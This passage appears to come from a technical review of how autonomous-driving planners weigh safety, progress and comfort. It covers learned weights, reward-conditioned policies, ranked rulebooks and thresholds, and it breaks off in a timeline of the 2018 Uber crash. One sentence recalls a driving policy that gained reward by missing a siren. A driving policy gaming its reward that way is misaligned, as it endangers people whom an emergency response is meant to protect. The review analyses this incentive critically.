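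A few findings hint that drivers' priorities change after dark. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites a road study whose authors thought that people drove faster after dark to stay alert, which would be an extra objective at night, but it also cites a study in which people slowed down after dark to stay safe. Different people may also be on the road at night. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that most drivers cared about the risk in front and behind, while the importance of speed, comfort and interaction varied from person to person. If faster drivers are more common at night, the average weights could change after dark even if no individual driver's priorities did.

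None of the road measurements above recorded the drivers' own estimates of risk, so they cannot settle the question. The answer matters for an autonomous vehicle because De Bellis and colleagues suggest that drivers may speed in poor light because low contrast makes movement look slower. If so, weights fitted to those drivers would make a car speed for no reason, since low contrast doesn't affect a speed measured from the wheels. In the earlier night-time merge, the car underestimated the risk and needed a heavier safety weight, but human recordings might produce a lighter one.

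### Learning from people who handle emergencies badly

Emergencies are rare in recorded driving, and human drivers do not always handle them well. The two 2019 systems ignored moving road users, so a car could not learn from their recordings to brake for a child or make way for an ambulance. Jiang and colleagues also list bias and incomplete coverage as limits of human demonstrations.

More recordings of ordinary driving would not solve this. If none of the planner's options ends in a collision, the predicted and recorded collisions are both zero, and the collision weight stays at its starting value. If some options end in a collision and the driver always avoids them, the weight rises until those options become very improbable. The recordings then show that a crash is much worse than a short delay, but a penalty of 4,000 points fits them almost as well as one of 40,000. The choice between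 those penalties can change what the car does when every option carries some risk.

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to copy a driver's priorities rather than the driver's movements. Someone who brakes too late for a child wanted to stop, so a car with the same priorities and quicker reactions would brake sooner. But this works only if the program accounts for the driver's delay. At 20 metres per second, the older drivers' extra 0.14 seconds at night adds 2.8 metres of travel before they brake. If the program assumes they saw the child as soon as the sensors detected it, it will treat those metres as a choice and lower the safety weight. The maximum-entropy formula allows for random mistakes, but not for consistent ones, such as always braking late.

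Engineers can learn weights for comfort and everyday driving style from people while using separate constraints to protect against crashes. In *Driving with Style*, the chosen plan must satisfy such constraints whatever the weights are. The 2020 system drove without collision checks to test whether learned weights could handle traffic alone. Rosbach and colleagues planned to combine it with constraints for use on real roads.

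*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes a system by Hu and colleagues that refines its safety constraints when the user takes over. These takeovers provide examples of situations that the car handles badly, but a user can take over only after noticing the danger.

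## One driving policy trained for many weightings

A planner can use newly learned weights in its next cycle, but an ordinary trained policy has no input for them. Engineers usually solve this with reward conditioning. They train a single policy under many weightings and give it the current weights as an input, alongside the camera images and the car's speed.

### Why old predictions do not fit new weights

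Many reinforcement learning methods train a network to predict the total reward that will follow each action. If the network predicts only the weighted sum, nobody can work out how much of it came from delay or discomfort. Predicting each objective separately is not enough either, because the predictions depend on how the car will drive later.

Suppose a car can take road A or road B. On A it can drive fast, with no delay and 10 units of discomfort, or gently, with 10 seconds of delay and no discomfort. On B it always has 3 seconds of delay and 3 units of discomfort. A policy trained only to avoid delay takes A and drives fast, so it predicts no delay and 10 units of discomfort for A. If only comfort now counts, a car choosing by those predictions takes B, with 3 units of discomfort. Driving gently on A would cause none, but the prediction for A assumes the car drives fast.

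Training a separate network for each objective fails differently. The delay network predicts 0 for A because it assumes fast driving, and the comfort network predicts 0 because it assumes gentle driving. With equal weights, A's predicted penalty is therefore 0, but its true penalty is 10, compared with 6 for B. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) reports poor results from adding up separately learned predictions and explains that the method can work only when one objective outweighs all the others.

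In 2005, Natarajan and Tadepalli posed the problem of weights that change over time. Their agent stored each policy it learned with that policy's score on every objective. When the weights changed, the agent started from the stored policy with the best total under the new weights and continued learning. The method worked for problems small enough to list every situation in a table, which rules out camera images.

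### A network that takes the weights as input

Abels and colleagues replaced the collection of policies with one network:

1. The network receives the observation and the current weights w. For each action, it predicts a list of values Q, one per objective.
2. The agent usually takes the action with the highest weighted sum w · Q, and occasionally a random one to explore.
3. It stores what happened, with a separate reward for each objective.
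4. The network learns from each stored step under two weightings, the current one and one picked at random from those it has met before.

The training target for a weighting w is

y = r + γ Q(s′, a*; w)

Here r is the list of rewards, s′ is the next state, a* is the action with the highest weighted sum in that state, and γ makes later rewards count slightly less. The training error is the average gap between target and prediction under the two weightings. In the road example, a single drive onto A gives the network two training targets. Under delay weights a* is driving fast, so the target is 0 delay and 10 discomfort, while under comfort weights a* is driving gently, so the target is 10 delay and 0 discomfort.

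The network was tested on a simulated mine cart that digs up two ores, sells them and pays for fuel. The weights are the prices of the ores and fuel. The possible prices fall into seven regions, each with its own best policy, so a small price change may leave the best policy unchanged or may send the cart to another mine. The table gives the average regret late in training, where regret is how far the cart's weighted total fell short of the best possible total.

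| Method | Weights jump every 50,000 steps | Weights drift to a new target over ten episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One network that never sees the weights | 0.275 | 0.258 |
| A stored network for each useful policy | 0.139 | 0.670 |
| Weights as input, learning only from the current ones | 0.316 | 0.065 |
| Weights as input, learning from current and earlier ones | 0.184 | 0.069 |
| The same, with a store of varied past episodes | 0.068 | 0.064 |

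When the weights stayed the same for a long time, a network trained only on the current weighting forgot the others and did worse than one that was not given the weights. Training on earlier weightings as well helped, but the agent's memory still filled up with recent experience. Adding a second memory that kept episodes with varied results solved most of that problem. The second memory also helped the stored networks when the weights changed suddenly, reducing their regret from 0.139 to 0.063. They still failed when the weights changed gradually, because no network had time to learn accurate values.

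The mine cart kept learning as prices changed, but the driving systems below finish training before the weighting changes, so their training has to cover every weighting they will need.

### Four driving styles in one policy

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) applied reward conditioning to city traffic in the CARLA simulator. A user sets weights for four objectives, and the weights add up to 1. The speed objective rewards staying close to a target based on the speed limit, and the comfort objective rewards smooth control. Efficiency here means saving fuel by using the throttle lightly at moderate speed. The aggressiveness objective rewards strong acceleration and fast turning.

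The rest of the reward is the same for every user. It penalises collisions, leaving the road, crossing into other lanes and speeding, and rewards progress along the route and braking for obstacles. No user can turn off the collision penalty, but the trade-off between safety and style still depends on the user's weights. A car at its target speed earns 1.75 points per step from the speed term if all the weight is on speed, and a perfectly smooth car earns 1.2 from the comfort term if all the weight is on comfort. The base collision penalty of 5 cancels about three steps of that speed reward or four of that comfort reward, and each step lasts a tenth of a second. A collision also ends the run and all further reward, which probably discourages collisions more than the penalty does.

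During training, the program draws new weights at random for each run. It also reuses stored experience under other weightings, much as the mine-cart network does, and adds a penalty when the predicted values do not line up with the weights.

Changing the weights clearly changes how the trained policy drives. In a right turn at a T-junction, the car reached about 4.1 metres per second with all the weight on speed and averaged around 2 with all the weight on comfort. Its peak sideways acceleration was 4.2 metres per second squared on the aggressive setting and 0.9 on the comfortable one. In another 480 runs, Surmann and colleagues varied one weight at a time and drew the others at random. More weight on comfort lowered jerk and speed, while more weight on aggressiveness raised jerk and acceleration. More weight on fuel efficiency lowered acceleration without slowing the car.

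The driving itself was much weaker. Ten separately trained policies drove seven routes of 300 to 800 metres under 540 weightings each. On average they completed 57% of a route. Their driving score, which also deducts for collisions and other infractions, was 42%. The policies did not have to obey traffic lights, and every pixel in their camera images was already labelled as road, vehicle and so on. With ordinary colour images, the driving score fell to 23%.

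These averages combine all the weightings, so they do not show whether the aggressive settings crashed more often. Surmann and colleagues also kept the weights constant during each measured run. Changing them mid-run could put the car in a state it would rarely reach under the new weights, such as entering a bend fast with all the weight on comfort. Reusing experience under other weightings should give the network some practice with such states, but the measurements do not test this.

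### Trucks that weigh energy against the driver's time

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani, 2026) trains a policy for a simulated articulated truck on a three-lane motorway. The policy adjusts the truck's speed and following distance and decides when to change lanes. The objectives are safety, energy and time, all measured in money. Safety is the revenue for arriving minus the cost of any collision, and time is the driver's pay. Unlike the city-driving policy, this one lets the operator change the weight on safety too.

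Measuring the objectives in money lets the operator adjust the weights to the changing fuel prices that Knox and colleagues described, without retraining the policy. If the price of energy doubles, the operator can double the energy weight and rescale all three weights to sum to one. Equal weights of one third each would then become one half for energy and one quarter for each of the others.

About half the time, the training program uses the weighting with the largest predicted improvement, and the rest of the time it uses weightings from earlier rounds. Pathare and colleagues then tested 500 evenly spaced weightings in five runs each, at three levels of traffic. In medium and heavy traffic, the policy produced a wide range of trade-offs between energy and time. On an empty road, the middle of the range was missing because trucks that drove slowly to save energy ran out of time before they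 arrived. The lowest total cost was 0.0012 euros per metre at every traffic level, the same as Pathare and colleagues calculated for a truck driving at the best constant speed.

The Pareto fronts include only weightings that had no collisions in five runs, which are too few to establish safety. A truck that crashes in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of completing five without a crash, so some of the 500 weightings may have avoided collisions by chance.

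A separate filter blocks any lane change unless there is enough room ahead in both lanes and behind in the new one. It applies whatever the weights are, so an operator in a hurry cannot override it. It does not cover braking or following distance, which still depend on the weights. When Pathare and colleagues removed the filter, fewer collision-free weightings remained on the front. The tests did not include junctions or city streets.

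### Random weights in training, fixed weights on the road

Reward conditioning can also give a policy more varied traffic to learn from. In self-play, every car in the simulator uses the policy being trained, so if they all had the same priorities, the policy would meet only one kind of driver. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) give each car its own random reward settings, which the policy receives as input, so some cars drive cautiously and others aggressively. They adapted this training from Gigaflow, a self-play system that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues published in 2025.

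The policy learned from 25 billion simulated steps. Rowe and colleagues then used it to teach a camera-based policy, which also receives each car's twelve settings, ten of which are weights. The weight on collisions ranges from 0 to 3 and the weight on running red lights from 0 to 1. After training, the engineers fix all twelve settings at values they call a "careful driver", with the collision and red-light weights at their maximum. The weight on speeding is 0, but the simulator caps each car's speed.

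The careful setting already uses the largest collision weight used in training, which is 3. Doubling it after dark, as in the merging example, would raise it to 6, well outside the training range. Halving the other weights instead would have a similar but not identical effect, because the reward for reaching the goal is always 1. The policy also could not learn about darkness, because the simulator does not show light or weather.

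Fixed caution lowered the policy's score in the hardest scenes of HUGSIM, a simulator built from recordings of real streets. In these scenes, other vehicles try to cause a collision. The careful policy often gave way until it was stuck, and scored 21.6. A similar network trained on recordings of human driving scored 32.5, partly because it drove fast enough to get away. Across all scenes, however, the careful policy's collisions happened at an average of 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the other network. Bolder weights might have freed the stuck car or made its crashes worse. Rowe and colleagues report results only for the careful setting, although their policy could have taken others.

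### Weights that adapt only during training

Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared adaptive weights with fixed ones in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*. They wanted to simulate how human drivers and pedestrians avoid each other when a car turns right across a crossing, so that developers could test automated vehicles in these encounters. They first trained a simulated driver and a simulated pedestrian on 336 real near misses, then continued the training in the CARLA simulator.

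The reward in CARLA has terms for collisions, reaching the goal and moving at realistic speeds. After each training episode, a formula updates the weight on each term k:

new wₖ = wₖ × exp(λ|Rₖ|) / (the sum of the same product over all three terms)

Rₖ is the term's average over the episode, and λ sets how fast the weights change. The formula gives more weight to whichever term was largest in size, whether it was a reward or a penalty. If λ is 1, the weights start equal, and a crash makes the averages −1 for collisions, 0 for the goal and −0.3 for speed, the collision weight rises from 33% to 54%. If the next episode has no crashes and the averages are 0, 0.5 and −0.3, the collision weight falls to 44%. The weights therefore depend on the rewards in the last episode and don't respond to danger in the present one.

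| Weighting | Collision / goal / speed weights | Collisions | Goal reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 18.4% | 71.2% |
| Mostly safety | 0.60 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| Mostly goal | 0.20 / 0.60 / 0.20 | 21.7% | 78.6% |
| Mostly speed | 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.60 | 15.3% | 72.8% |
| Safety and goal | 0.45 / 0.45 / 0.10 | 13.8% | 76.4% |
| Safety and speed | 0.45 / 0.10 / 0.45 | 11.2% | 73.1% |
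| Goal and speed | 0.10 / 0.45 / 0.45 | 23.5% | 77.9% |
| Adaptive | Changes after each episode | 8.3% | 81.2% |

With adaptive weights, the vehicle had fewer collisions and reached its goal more often than with any of the seven fixed weightings. Pu and colleagues suggest that adaptive weights work better across the different phases of an encounter. But the weights stay the same throughout an episode, so they cannot shift as a pedestrian gets closer. The adaptive scheme may instead have improved training. A fixed weighting outside the seven might also have matched it, since none of the seven put more than 0.60 on collisions. The paper gives one figure per weighting, with no measure of spread.

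There are other reasons the result does not carry over to a car on the road. The driver was meant to reproduce human behaviour, including close calls, and it hit the pedestrian in 8.3% of dangerous encounters, which would be unacceptable for an automated driver. Real pedestrians also do not train together with the cars they meet. The simulated pedestrian did, and it learned to avoid collisions, so part of the improvement may be due to the pedestrian.

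CORAL's weights likewise change only during training, but on a fixed timetable. Saleem and Kim move to the next of their five stages after a set number of steps, whether or not the policy has learned the current one. From the first stage to the fifth, the weight on progress falls from 1.00 to 0.75, the weight on following the route rises from 0.20 to 1.00, and the weight on traffic rules rises from 0 to 1.00.

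Their ablation tested the changing weights and the lengthening routes separately. The policy reached its goal in 99% of test runs when trained with both, 90% with changing weights alone, 72% with lengthening routes alone and 55% with neither. The changing weights made the larger difference, though each figure comes from a single training run. Although the rule weight was at its highest in the last stage, the finished policy still ran 347 of the 986 red lights it met across eight simulated towns. A high weight increases the penalty for a violation during training, but does not ensure that the policy learns to avoid it.

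### Who or what sets the weights

A conditioned policy can respond to new weights at its next step, which comes a tenth of a second later in the city-driving system. A language model takes seconds to produce new weights, though it could still pass on requests that passengers make in words. None of the three conditioned systems includes a context detector. Users or operators choose the weights in two of them, and engineers fix the weights in the third. A siren or nightfall would not change the weights until another program recognised it and supplied new ones, and that program would be prone to the false alarms and misses described earlier.

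None of these rewards has a term for delaying an ambulance either, and new weights cannot supply a missing objective.

An advantage of drawing the weights at random is that the car's actions in training never affect which weights it gets. The policy therefore has no incentive to avoid or trigger a switch, unlike the car that gained 18 points by missing a siren. For the same reason, it has no incentive to prepare for a switch.

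None of the three studies reports how its policy drives under weights outside the training range, where a network's output can be unpredictable. The city-driving system's training range covered every mixture of the four styles, but the weight on the core safety terms stayed fixed, so engineers who wanted to double that weight at night would have to retrain the policy.

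## A fixed order of priorities in place of changing weights

Some researchers prefer to rank the objectives rather than trade them off. They set the ranking once, with harm to people at the top and comfort near the bottom, and keep it in all driving conditions. A siren, a wet road or a pedestrian changes which rules apply and which manoeuvres are possible, but not the ranking.

The best argument for a fixed order is that misreading the scene cannot lower the priority of a hazard the car has detected. If the weights change with context and a detector reports too early that a merge is over, the car gives less weight to avoiding a crash relative to speed. A car with a fixed order can still misread the scene and miss a hazard.

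### Crossing a line to avoid a person

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the approach used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule about people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. When every rule has its own rank, this is a lexicographic order, and a lower rule matters only when outcomes tie on all the higher ones.

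In one of their examples, a car cannot stop before an obstacle but can avoid it by crossing a double solid line. In an invented case, a car faces a similar choice when it is travelling at 14 metres per second and a person steps out 12 metres ahead. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 14 metres to stop.

| Option | 1. Speed at which it hits a person | 2. Solid line crossed | 3. Delay |
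| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold speed | 14 m/s | No | 0 s |
| Brake in lane | 5.3 m/s | No | 4 s |
| Cross the line | 0 | Yes | 1 s |

Crossing is best on the first rule, so the car crosses. Under the same order of rules, the car would brake if a cyclist were coming the other way, because crossing could then mean a faster impact than braking. It would hold its speed on an empty road, where all three options score 0 on the first rule, crossing is worse on the second, and holding speed takes the least time.

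A weighted sum with 4,000 points for a collision and 10 for crossing a line would lead to the same three choices. Under a fixed order, however, no saving of time, however large, can make up for a worse score on the top rule. A weakness of both methods is that, if no rule covers an ambulance's delay, neither would choose to cross a line to let it pass, because crossing worsens one score and improves none.

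Engineers can leave some rules unranked. For example, a car passing a stopped vehicle may have to either drive too close to it or leave its lane. If clearance and lane keeping are unranked, neither plan is better, and a manufacturer can rank the two rules later. Censi and colleagues proved that three kinds of change never reverse an earlier strict preference: ranking two unranked rules, merging equally ranked rules into one, and adding a rule at the very bottom. A country could therefore extend an international rulebook in these ways without reversing its strict preferences. A new rule about ambulances would have to rank above the rule against crossing a solid line, so this theorem would not cover it.

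A rulebook can merge rules using a weighted sum, so it can keep safety as the top priority and still use weights for lower priorities. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats weighted sums and lexicographic orders as special cases of a rulebook.

nuTonomy's own rulebooks had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They considered only the place of human safety at the top to be beyond discussion. Even collisions needed ranking. In one planning test, the car was doing 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one of them coming the wrong way in its own lane. When all collisions counted alike, the car swerved into the other lane, where it had more room to brake. When collisions that were its own fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in lane and accepted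 a faster impact. A strict order allows any amount of harm under a lower rule to avoid the slightest violation of a higher one.

### Learning to drive by elimination

Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy that follows an order with some slack. At each step it eliminates actions in four stages:

1. A hand-written rule removes impossible lane changes.
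2. A safety network predicts a value for each remaining action. The car keeps those within 0.2 of the best.
3. A network for traffic rules does the same with the actions that are left.
4. A hand-written rule for speed and comfort picks from the rest.

Suppose the predicted safety values are −0.05 for braking, −0.15 for holding speed and −0.60 for accelerating. With a cut-off of −0.25, only braking and holding speed remain, and the later stages select between them.

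In 1,000 simulated trips, this policy collided in 10.9%, while a network trained on a weighted sum collided in 32.9%. A version of the policy that also learned about each nearby vehicle separately collided in 3.6%. Li and Czarnecki tried several weightings for the comparison network without much improvement, though they acknowledge that a good one may exist. The fixed order may not explain the whole difference, because the ordered policies also had separate networks for safety and traffic rules and got part of their behaviour from hand-written rules.

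The slack of 0.2 was only a starting value, adjusted by hand for safety before the tests. The formula also lets the loss build up over a trip, to at most 0.2/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards. If γ is 0.9, the limit is 2 points. A collision subtracts 1 point, so the guarantee would permit a policy that is certain to crash. *Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applied the same kind of method in the CARLA driving simulator.

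Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, found further problems with this family of algorithms. The equation that ordinary value learning relies on does not hold for ordered objectives, so learning may not settle on the right policy. In some tasks where reaching the goal is the top objective, the agent may never reach it. Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly, in a direction that improves the most important unmet objective without harming those ranked above it.

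### The car that never moves

Without any slack, the car in the earlier merging example would never merge. Merging has a collision probability of 0.0005 and waiting has a lower one, so a strict order of priorities would make the car wait at every gap. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* also warns that a policy might choose a negligible gain in clearance over real progress and keep the car where it is.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, answers with a fixed threshold for each rule:

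r_risk = max(ρ − γ, 0)

Here ρ is the risk of violating the rule and γ is now the threshold. Designers choose how to measure the risk, for instance by the average violation or the average of the worst cases. With a threshold of 0.001, merging and waiting both score 0 on collisions, so the car chooses by progress and merges.

A fixed threshold also keeps the car's preferences consistent, whereas slack can make them circular. Take three plans with safety values of 0 for A, −0.15 for B and −0.30 for C, where C is the fastest and A the slowest. With a slack of 0.2, A and B tie on safety, so B beats A because it is faster. C beats B for the same reason. But A is safer than C by more than the slack, so A beats C. Offered all three, a car using Li and Czarnecki's method eliminates C and picks B. If A becomes unavailable, the car picks C instead, even though it would not have chosen A. Wongpiromsarn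 proved that fixed thresholds never produce such a circle.

However, a car with a threshold ignores differences in collision risk below it. If the threshold is 0.001, the car would choose a collision probability of 0.0009 over one of 0.0001 to save a tenth of a second. At 4,000 points per collision, it would take on 3.2 points of extra risk to save 0.1 points of time. Designers could add a lower-ranked rule that weighs the remaining risk against delay, but that brings weights back for most everyday decisions.

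### Preordered objectives

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* builds an order into both training and driving. Its five objectives are safety (no collisions and no leaving the road), risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. For each one, the network predicts a range of total future rewards for every action, from unlucky outcomes to lucky ones. The program then compares actions as follows:

1. At each point in the range, from the worst luck to the best, it takes the highest value that any action reaches. Together these values form an ideal.
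2. It scores each action by its average distance from the ideal, where less is better.
3. If two actions differ by more than a tolerance ε, the better one wins on that objective.
4. Otherwise the next objective in the order decides.

Suppose the normalised risk rewards in bad, middling and good luck are −1, 0 and 0 for waiting, and −3, 0 and 1 for going. The ideal is −1, 0 and 1. On average, waiting is 0.33 from the ideal and going is 0.67, a difference of 0.33. If ε is 0.2, the difference exceeds it and the car waits. If ε is 0.4, the two options tie on risk, and the car may go to make progress.

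The formula reduces to a comparison of averages, although the paper presents it as a comparison of whole distributions. A rare disaster therefore counts only through its effect on the average. Because no action can exceed the ideal at any point, an action's average distance from the ideal is the ideal's average minus its own, and the ideal's average cancels out when the program compares two actions. In the example, the averages are −0.33 and −0.67, which differ by the same 0.33.

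The tests took place in CARLA at three junctions without traffic lights, none of which the policies had seen in training. Each figure averages three training runs with three evaluations each. Full traffic means the maximum number of vehicles and obstacles allowed.

| Method | Success, half traffic | Success, full traffic | Collisions, full traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 73.7% | 43.4% | 53.8% |
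| Weighted sum, larger network | 70.4% | 49.8% | 48.5% |
| Order, tolerance 0.4 | 76.3% | 45.5% | 51.2% |
| Order, tolerance 0.2 | 81.6% | 63.7% | 35.3% |
| Order, tolerance 0.2, risk and lane keeping unranked | 79.7% | 64.2% | 34.3% |
| Order, tolerance 0.2, applied only when choosing actions | 81.6% | 61.2% | 33.5% |

The ordered policy did much better than either weighted sum with the smaller tolerance, but it lost most of its advantage in full traffic with the larger one. Changing the tolerance had more effect than changing whether risk ranked above lane keeping, which hardly mattered. The paper reports only these two tolerances.

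The policy in the last row had slightly fewer collisions than the one trained with the order, but in 4% of trips it neither arrived, crashed nor left the road, compared with 0.3%. It presumably ran out of time on those trips, possibly because it stood still. The difference in collisions is small enough to be chance, and a policy that crashes on a third of its trips is far from ready for a street.

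With a tolerance of 0.4, success in full traffic fell from 45.5% to 22.4% when the program judged actions by the average of their worst outcomes. The same tolerance may be too strict or too loose for those averages, so this is weak evidence against caution about rare events.

### Rewards arranged in layers

The weighted sums in that comparison take their weights from an earlier hierarchical design in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025). Risk and progress each have a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625, so each level counts a quarter as much as the one above. A collision ends the trip and incurs a penalty of 25 to 50 points, depending on speed. The risk term rises when another vehicle comes closer than the distance the car would need in the worst case, such as when the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can.

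Rulebooks often rank progress last. Abouelazm and colleagues rank it equal to risk, because a policy that gets little reward for progress may learn to stay parked. In full traffic, adding the risk term reduced collisions from 62.7% to 38.8% and raised successful trips from 36.3% to 48.4%. It also raised the share of trips that ended off the road from 0% to 12.8%, perhaps because the car swerved to keep its distance. Collisions and leaving the road share the top level of the hierarchy, so the hierarchy did not stop the policy from reducing one while increasing the other.

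The hierarchy is still a weighted sum, so a large gain in style can outweigh a small loss of progress. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) avoids this with a reward that increases more for satisfying a rule than for satisfying all lower-priority rules combined. When each rule is either satisfied or broken, fixed weights can reproduce the order of priorities exactly. For three such rules, rewards of 4, 2 and 1 are enough.

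Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, apply a similar idea to a network that plans four seconds ahead from a camera image. A plan meets hard safety (F = 1) if it causes no collision, stays on the drivable area and keeps an adequate time to collision (TTC). The reward is

R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F)S + 0.25FP

where S measures safety margins and P measures progress, both from 0 to 1. An unsafe plan earns at most 1 and a safe one at least 2, and progress earns nothing until the plan is safe.

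They compared this with training the same initial network directly on NAVSIM's overall score. Both rewards raised the progress score from 82.0 to 87.2. Training on the overall score lowered the collision score from 98.7 to 98.2 and the TTC score from 95.9 to 94.9, whereas the layered reward left both unchanged. The layered reward also gave more detailed feedback about margins, so the ordering may account for only part of the benefit.

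The order of priorities is strict only when the outcome is certain. Suppose a slow plan always gets a reward of 2.5, while a faster one gets 2.525 if it is safe and 0.5 if it is not. Training that maximises the average reward favours the faster plan if its chance of being unsafe is below about 1.2%. On the road, the trained network produces its plan without a further safety check.

### Does the order depend on context too?

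In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) sort 19 driving rules into groups and argue that the order of the groups should change with the situation. For an ambulance on duty, progress may rank above keeping to the correct side of the road. Predictability may matter more in dense traffic, and keeping distance should have higher priority for a vehicle with weak brakes.

The researchers tested one default order against human judgments of alternative manoeuvres in 92 scenes. This order matched people's preferred choice about 81% of the time. When the researchers kept safety first but chose the best order of the other groups for each scene, agreement rose to 85–86%. They take this as proof that human priorities depend on context. But they appear to have chosen each order using the same judgments they then scored it on. Picking the best of 24 possible orders for every scene would raise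 agreement somewhat even if people's priorities never changed.

Defenders of a fixed order can also explain the examples differently. An ambulance on duty is exempt from some rules, so being on duty changes which rules apply. Weak brakes lengthen the stopping distance, which a clearance rule can take into account. In one scene, pedestrians walked close to the car and the default order favoured swerving, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rule should distinguish between gaps the car closes and gaps others close, which would correct the rule without changing the order.

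Thresholds are harder to defend in this way. Suppose crossing the line for an ambulance adds 0.002 to the collision probability and the threshold is 0.001. The car will not cross, however long the patient waits. If engineers raise the threshold for emergencies, they need a context detector again. Defenders can reply that an acceptable collision probability has a plain meaning, so a regulator can debate it more easily than a weight of 150. Raising one threshold also leaves the ranking of the other objectives alone, whereas changing one weight alters its ratio to all the rest. Some defenders would accept the result in the ambulance case, since they do not want to increase the danger to others to save one person time, even a patient.

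### What engineers can check in advance

A fixed order of priorities is easy to inspect. If harm to people ranks above solid lines, a reviewer knows that the car will never prefer hitting someone to crossing a line, whatever the units or the scene, provided its predictions are right. With weights, the reviewer also needs to know the smallest penalty for harm and the largest possible gain on everything else, and has to repeat the check for every set of weights. For six contexts, the reviewer has to check six sets of weights, the 30 possible switches between them, and the context detector.

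Part of that work can be shortened because the total is linear in the weights. If one plan beats another at every combination of the weights' lowest and highest allowed values, it also beats it everywhere in between. Four weights give 16 combinations to check. However, the result holds only for one pair of plans in one scene, while the reviewer's conclusion about the order applies to every pair in every scene.

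Following the order exactly takes more computing, because an MPC planner with three ranks of rules has to solve four optimisation problems in each cycle, one for each rank and one for performance. Engineers often solve a single problem instead, minimising a weighted sum with widely spaced weights such as 1,000, 100 and 10. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, worked out when the weighted sum gives the same plan as following the order exactly.

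Whether a large weight can keep a car behind a line depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose the car gains g points of performance for each metre it goes over the line. If the penalty for going x metres over is w × x, the car stays behind the line when w is larger than g. If the penalty is w × x², the best choice is x = g/(2w), which shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero. For example, if g is 100 and w is 1,000, the car goes 5 centimetres over.

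Even with the first kind of penalty, the right weights kept changing. For recorded scenes in the nuPlan simulator, Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated weights that reproduced the order of priorities exactly at one moment, then tested them at other moments. The weights still worked in 85 of 219 comparisons, and no single set worked throughout any of the 14 episodes. When they checked one episode every tenth of a second, only 9 of 82 sets still worked at the next step. A monitor meant to detect when the weights had stopped working caught 55% of the cases.

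These tests require exact agreement, so a set of weights that fails them may still produce nearly the same driving. In simulated driving, the calculated weights did not do significantly better than the usual widely spaced ones. The results still complicate the choice between a fixed order and changing weights, because a planner with time for only one optimisation may have to change its weights from moment to moment to keep its priorities the same.

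Checking the order of the rules also doesn't show whether each rule measures the right thing. Chang and colleagues kept the order the same but judged whether a car was on the correct side of the road by its centre instead of its whole outline, and 69 of the preferences between manoeuvres changed.

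## Two crashes with the wrong emergency response: Uber 2018 and Cruise 2023

Weights and fixed priorities both depend on the software's predictions about the scene and on whether the car is allowed to act on them. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian, but its emergency rules kept it from braking hard. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian and then switched to the wrong emergency response because its software had misjudged where she was. Neither company published its planner's weights, but the investigations describe the limits, delays and prepared responses that governed the two cars.

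### Tempe: five seconds of changing labels

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The night was dry and street lamps lit the road. The car was travelling at about 71 kilometres per hour when a woman pushing a bicycle walked across the road, away from any crossing.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions. It generally expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous positions. The table follows the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

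| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown by turns | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
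| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

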